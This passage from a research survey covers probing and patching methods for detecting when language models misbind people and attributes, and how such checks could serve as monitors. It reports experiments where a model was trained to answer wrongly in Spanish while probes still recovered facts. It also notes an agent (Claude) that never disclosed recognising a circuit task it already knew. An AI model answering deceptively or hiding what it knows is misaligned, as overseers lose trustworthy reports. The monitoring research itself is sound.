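The probes in the first two steps use one direction for each value, such as "nurse". To compute it, the researchers took the average activation at tokens with that value and subtracted the average over all values of the same kind. Each probe returns the value whose direction overlaps most with the activation, or nothing if that overlap is below a threshold.

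Finding the binding subspace is harder. Feng and colleagues took texts with two people and two countries, moved both people's markers to the midpoint between them, and did the same with the countries' markers. The model then gave the right answer about who lived where a probability of about 0.5, which is chance level.

Next, they considered adding a small vector *x* at the first person and *y* at that person's country, and subtracting both at the second pair. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the average probability of the right answer. It rises if *x* and *y* work as matching markers, so the second derivatives

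*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*

show which directions at the people match which directions at the countries. The researchers kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. If *u*_i is one of these directions and σ_i its strength, the match between the activations at tokens *s* and *t* is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = Σ_i σ_i² (*u*_i·*h*_s)(*u*_i·*h*_t)

Swapping this part of the activations between two people made the model swap their attributes, which is evidence that the model uses these directions. This also worked for a third person, although the directions came from texts with only two people. A subspace trained directly to produce such swaps in two-person texts failed on swaps between the second and third person.

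### Accuracy, and answers that contradict the text

The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. The probes learned only from texts that followed a fixed template. GPT-3.5 then rewrote these texts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish.

The table compares using the probes with asking the model about each fact. Overlap is the number of facts in both the returned list and the correct list, divided by the number in either list.

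| Text | Probes, all six facts right | Probes, overlap | Asking, all six facts right | Asking, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short story | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Story in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Short story, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Story in Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
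| Story in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

A list with five correct facts and one attribute attached to the wrong person has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71. On the English stories where the probes made any mistakes, the average overlap works out to about 0.78, so they typically made about one mistake per story.

Many of these mistakes come from probes picking out the wrong words, not from binding. On the English stories, the name probe found the right set of names 99% of the time, but the probes for countries, occupations and foods were right only 92%, 88% and 85% of the time. If these errors were independent, all four probes would find the right words in about 68% of stories, before any words are paired. On the Spanish stories, the food probe was right only 58% of the time.

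The last four rows cover two of the three settings in which the model's answers contradicted the text. In one, the prompt began with an instruction to always answer the opposite, which ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. In the other, the researchers trained the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish. The probes still recovered most of the facts, but they got all six right only 9% of the time, so the "faithful" facts were rarely a complete record.

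The third setting tested for gender bias, using texts that stated the genders and occupations of two people and sometimes went against stereotypes. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still did worse on the texts that went against stereotypes. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model links people to attributes and how it answers. This is the only one of the three settings with evidence that the links themselves were sometimes wrong.

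In the other two, the model had probably linked everything correctly and then given a wrong answer. A method that always returned what the text says would do well on those two but would never find a misbinding. A direct test would be to swap two people's markers, so that the model mixes them up, and check whether the probes return the swapped facts.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) had a similar problem when it probed a DeepSeek model's reasoning about security flaws. The probes recovered key steps of the reasoning with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98. But the reasoning was part of the model's input, so the probes may only have shown that the model had read it. Their advantage over text-only classifiers was no greater for the model's own reasoning than for another model's.

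### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have repeated the whole method on a larger model. Several studies have tested parts of it, or simpler alternatives.

Ravulapalli and colleagues used ordinary probes to read which task went with the name in a question. When the eight models they tested answered wrongly, the probes found the right task about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. For gpt-oss-20B, Ravulapalli and Chadha report 73%.

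A score based on disagreement between the probe and the model detected wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher. The probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement.

If a probe finds the right answer in a model's activations when the model answers wrongly, that doesn't necessarily mean the model lost the answer at the last step. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a small example. Suppose a model always gives the first of two options a score of 0, and gives the second −1 when that option is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always picks the first option, so a probe could be right on every error. But the final scores also contain the right answer, because the second option's score shows whether that option is right.

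In a small, exploratory comparison on Pythia-1.4B at the end of training, reading the final activations had no detectable advantage over reading the scores of the possible answers when the model answered incorrectly. If this holds for other models, an auditor who can see these scores but not the activations might still detect some misbindings.

Dawlah and colleagues tested word-linked directions in models with up to 27 billion parameters and found that these directions contained little information about who had acted on whom. When they removed the directions from the activation and probed what was left, they could still identify who had acted on whom with 95 to 98% accuracy. A monitor that reads only the word-linked directions would therefore miss most of this information.

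They also tried to change which person the model represented as the actor by pushing its activations along a direction for that role. This affected the binding no more than pushing along a direction for somebody who wasn't in the sentence. A separate check of the editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

A probe's result also depends on which token it is applied to. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that text-only Qwen models represent an entity's attributes less clearly at the entity's own token than versions trained with images do. The text-only models seem to rely more on position. A probe applied to the token "Bob" might therefore detect little about Bob's attributes, even though the model can answer questions about him.

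### What each method can show

The table compares the main options, including whether each shows only the presence of information or also its use.

| Method | What it needs | What it can reveal | Presence or use | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Misbinding, merge | Presence | Word associations and other accidental patterns |
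| Multi-slot probe | Activations and many labelled texts about several people | Misbinding or merge of neighbouring people | Presence | People from much earlier, who are hard to read |
| Propositional probes | Activations and fixed lists of names and attributes | Misbinding; also merge and split, by comparing mentions | Presence | Misread words, shared names, more than two people |
| Clustering of mentions | Activations for many labelled mentions | Merge, split | Presence | Too few mentions, or differences in wording |
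| Patching | Activations one can change, and a matching second text | Any of the failures, if one can predict how the answer should change | Use | Patches that damage the model or carry over other information |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | A trained autoencoder and labels for its features | Clues to misbinding, merge or split | Presence, unless one also changes the feature | Wrong labels and missing features |
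| Role probes | Activations and text with role tags | Speaker confusion | Presence | Text in the style of another role |
| Plain questioning | Only the model's answers | Any of the failures, as the model describes them | Neither | The wording of the question |

Word associations are a particular problem for probes when the person is famous. "Curie" and "physicist" often appear together, so a probe might return "physicist" for a text in which Curie is a baker. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) proposes a check and applies it to four published results. The check is to train the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which are the same in every text. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the model's activations, the original probe's success is no evidence that the model linked the person and the attribute in this text.

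Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of tasks and models. In 5 of them, a vector steered the model's output even though three ways of reading the activations had failed to find the answer. A probe's failure to tell two people apart is therefore weak evidence that the model has merged them.

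Even when a method finds information about the right thing, that information may have little to do with the model's behaviour. Gupta and Tembey found that classifiers trained to detect unwanted instructions did better on the texts whose instructions the model ignored.

Patching can show that a model uses a representation, but only if researchers decide beforehand what should change. Li and Webb counted an edit as successful only if the network gave the other entity's attribute, and they tested it on entities they had not used to calculate the edit. A looser standard can mislead. When Bogdan and Lindsey steered Alice's own trait to conflict with Bob's, the model became more likely to report a conflict. But steering in the opposite direction had the same effect, which suggests that both edits were damaging the model.

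Other tools translate activations into ordinary language, so a researcher could use them to ask how many Drs Patel a model represents without training a probe for that question. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), these tools can't recover information missing from the activations, and their output can include fabricated details. If a tool reported two doctors when the model had merged them into one, it would hide the merge.

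### An invented example with two doctors

This example is hypothetical, and its results are predictions rather than measurements. A file begins "Dr Patel is a dentist in Leeds. Another Dr Patel is a surgeon in York." It then reports that the surgeon lost his licence in 2019. Later sentences call each doctor just "Dr Patel", with enough context to tell them apart. A user asks for a summary, and the model writes that Dr Patel, the dentist from Leeds, lost her licence in 2019.

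The table compares two possible causes: a misbinding that arose as the model read the file, and a merge in which the summary happened to mention only one of the two jobs.

| Method | Result for a misbinding | Result for a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how many Drs Patel there are | Two | One |
| Asking whether the surgeon lost his licence | No | Yes |
| Linear probe for which doctor a later "Dr Patel" is | Tells them apart | Does no better than guessing |
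| Multi-slot probe at the sentence about the licence | Dentist in the current-entity slot, surgeon in the prior-entity slot | Both jobs in the current-entity slot |
| Propositional probes | The lost licence and Leeds match the dentist; York matches the surgeon | The lost licence, Leeds and York match both mentions equally well |
| Clustering of later mentions | Two clusters | One cluster |
| Patching that exchanges the doctors' markers | The lost licence moves to the surgeon | Nothing changes |
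| Sparse-autoencoder features at later mentions | Dentist or surgeon, depending on the mention | Dentist and surgeon together |
| Role probe | Text from a file | Text from a file |

Several of these tests work only on later mentions, because the activation at the first "Patel" cannot contain anything about the surgeon. Those mentions should also use the bare name, because the word "surgeon" would let a probe tell the two people apart even if the model had merged them. The surrounding words might do the same. Running the same probe on the text alone would show how much all these words help it.

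Propositional probes have trouble with namesakes because they label each person by name. Their list would read "Patel, Leeds", "Patel, York" and "Patel, lost licence" in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires tracking which mention each attribute matched and comparing the mentions. This comparison could also help find splits, because Feng and colleagues found that different mentions of the same person share a marker. If "Ms Okafor" and "Ada" had clearly different markers, the model might be treating her as two people.

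Clustering needs far more mentions than one file contains. Researchers would have to write many versions of the file, with different names and details, and hope that the model makes the same mistake in them.

Asking questions is the easiest way to start, but the model may answer "two" only because the question makes it go back to the first two sentences.

The model might instead link the licence to the surgeon but retrieve it for the dentist by mistake. Most of the probes would then return the correct facts, as they did when the prompt told Tulu to answer the opposite. Patching the last token before the error could show whether the lookup had gone wrong.

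### Feature labels that describe the wrong person

A sparse autoencoder can produce many thousands of features, so researchers often use a language model to label them. The labelling model receives the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common, based mainly on the words right around where the feature activates.

Bogdan and Lindsey warn that labelling can go wrong for features that describe the previous person. Suppose a feature means "the previous person is a surgeon". In the file, it would be active at the dentist's mentions whenever the surgeon came just before. If the labelling model calls it "surgeon", an auditor may conclude that the audited model has merged the two doctors, when the feature only describes the person mentioned before the dentist. If the labelling model looks only at the nearest words, it may miss the surgeon and choose a vague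 label such as "medical staff".

This warning is based on the slot experiments, which used probes rather than sparse autoencoders, so nobody knows how many labels are wrong in this way. One could test a label by writing pairs of texts that are identical except that the surgeon comes first in one and second in the other. A feature for the current person should be active at the surgeon's own mentions in both texts, while a feature for the previous person should be active only at the mentions that follow.

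The set of features may also be incomplete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so it had been missing information. They also found that features can often be combinations of simpler ones. A single feature for "Dr Patel" is therefore poor evidence that the model has merged the dentist and the surgeon, since a larger autoencoder might have a separate feature for each.

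### Can an AI system do the investigation?

Tracing one error through a model can take experts weeks, so researchers have started giving this work to AI agents. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues examined how to evaluate such agents. Their agent used Claude Opus 4.1 to run experiments on the parts of a circuit, describe what each part does and group similar parts. GPT-5 then judged whether the descriptions matched those human researchers had published for six circuits.

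The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but a high score on this test can be misleading for several reasons.

Claude could already give at least one of the answers without running any experiments. When asked about the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct completion is Mary, it listed the individual attention heads and their functions. During the investigation, it never mentioned that it recognised the task. It could also guess roughly how the circuit for objects in boxes works, again without experiments.

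Published descriptions can also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in the Mary and John circuit of a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. In 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent scored against the published label would lose points for reporting this correctly.

The score also doesn't measure how the agent reached its conclusions. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls for each part of a circuit and tested its ideas on new sentences. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and had to answer in one go scored about as well.

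Claude didn't rely on memory alone. When the researchers mixed shuffled data into the experimental results for the Mary and John circuit, its accuracy fell sharply once shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mixture. Smaller amounts had little effect, which could mean that memory filled some gaps.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups for the circuit about boxes scored 0.17, the agent's averaged −0.13 and random groups −0.24. The researchers call this a proof of concept. It tests whether the agent has grouped the heads well, but an agent could group them well and still misdescribe what a group does.

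A more direct option for identity confusion would be to exchange two people's markers in some texts, leave others alone, and ask the agent which texts contain a misbinding and where it arose. Researchers would know the answers, and the agent could not have read them in a paper.

### What a monitor would still need

The most immediate problem is false alarms, because propositional probes made at least one mistake in 45% of the English stories. Suppose a monitor compared the probes' list with the model's summary of each story, and 10 of 1,000 summaries contained a real misbinding while the rest were correct. The monitor would raise about 445 false alarms and find at most 10 errors. Checking only serious claims, such as a lost licence, would reduce the number of false alarms, but researchers would first have to measure the error rate for those claims in ordinary documents.

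A monitor also has to handle more people and more kinds of facts. In texts with three people, the match scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Each probe chose from a list of between 14 and 60 values, while real documents can say almost anything about a person. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that training such a probe requires already knowing the true facts. Feng and colleagues say the method would also have to cover changes over time and who did what to whom.

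Patching every answer would be too slow, since each test requires running the model again on a matching text. A practical system might run checks that take little compute on every answer, use probes on answers that look suspicious, and use patching only when the cause of an error matters. Automatic correction would need separate testing. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that steering a partly trained Pythia-1.4B towards the probe's choice corrected some errors but made enough correct answers wrong to lower overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. The same method helped the fully trained model.

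Any monitor that reads activations should also have to outperform a simpler one, in which a second model checks the answer against the documents and identifies which Dr Patel each document is about. The simpler monitor works on closed models, and it can catch the false sentence about the dentist whether a misbinding, a merge or a failed lookup caused it. Reading activations could add more when a model answers from memory and there is no document to check against. But propositional probes read facts from text in the model's context, and nobody appears to have shown that they can also read facts stored in its weights.
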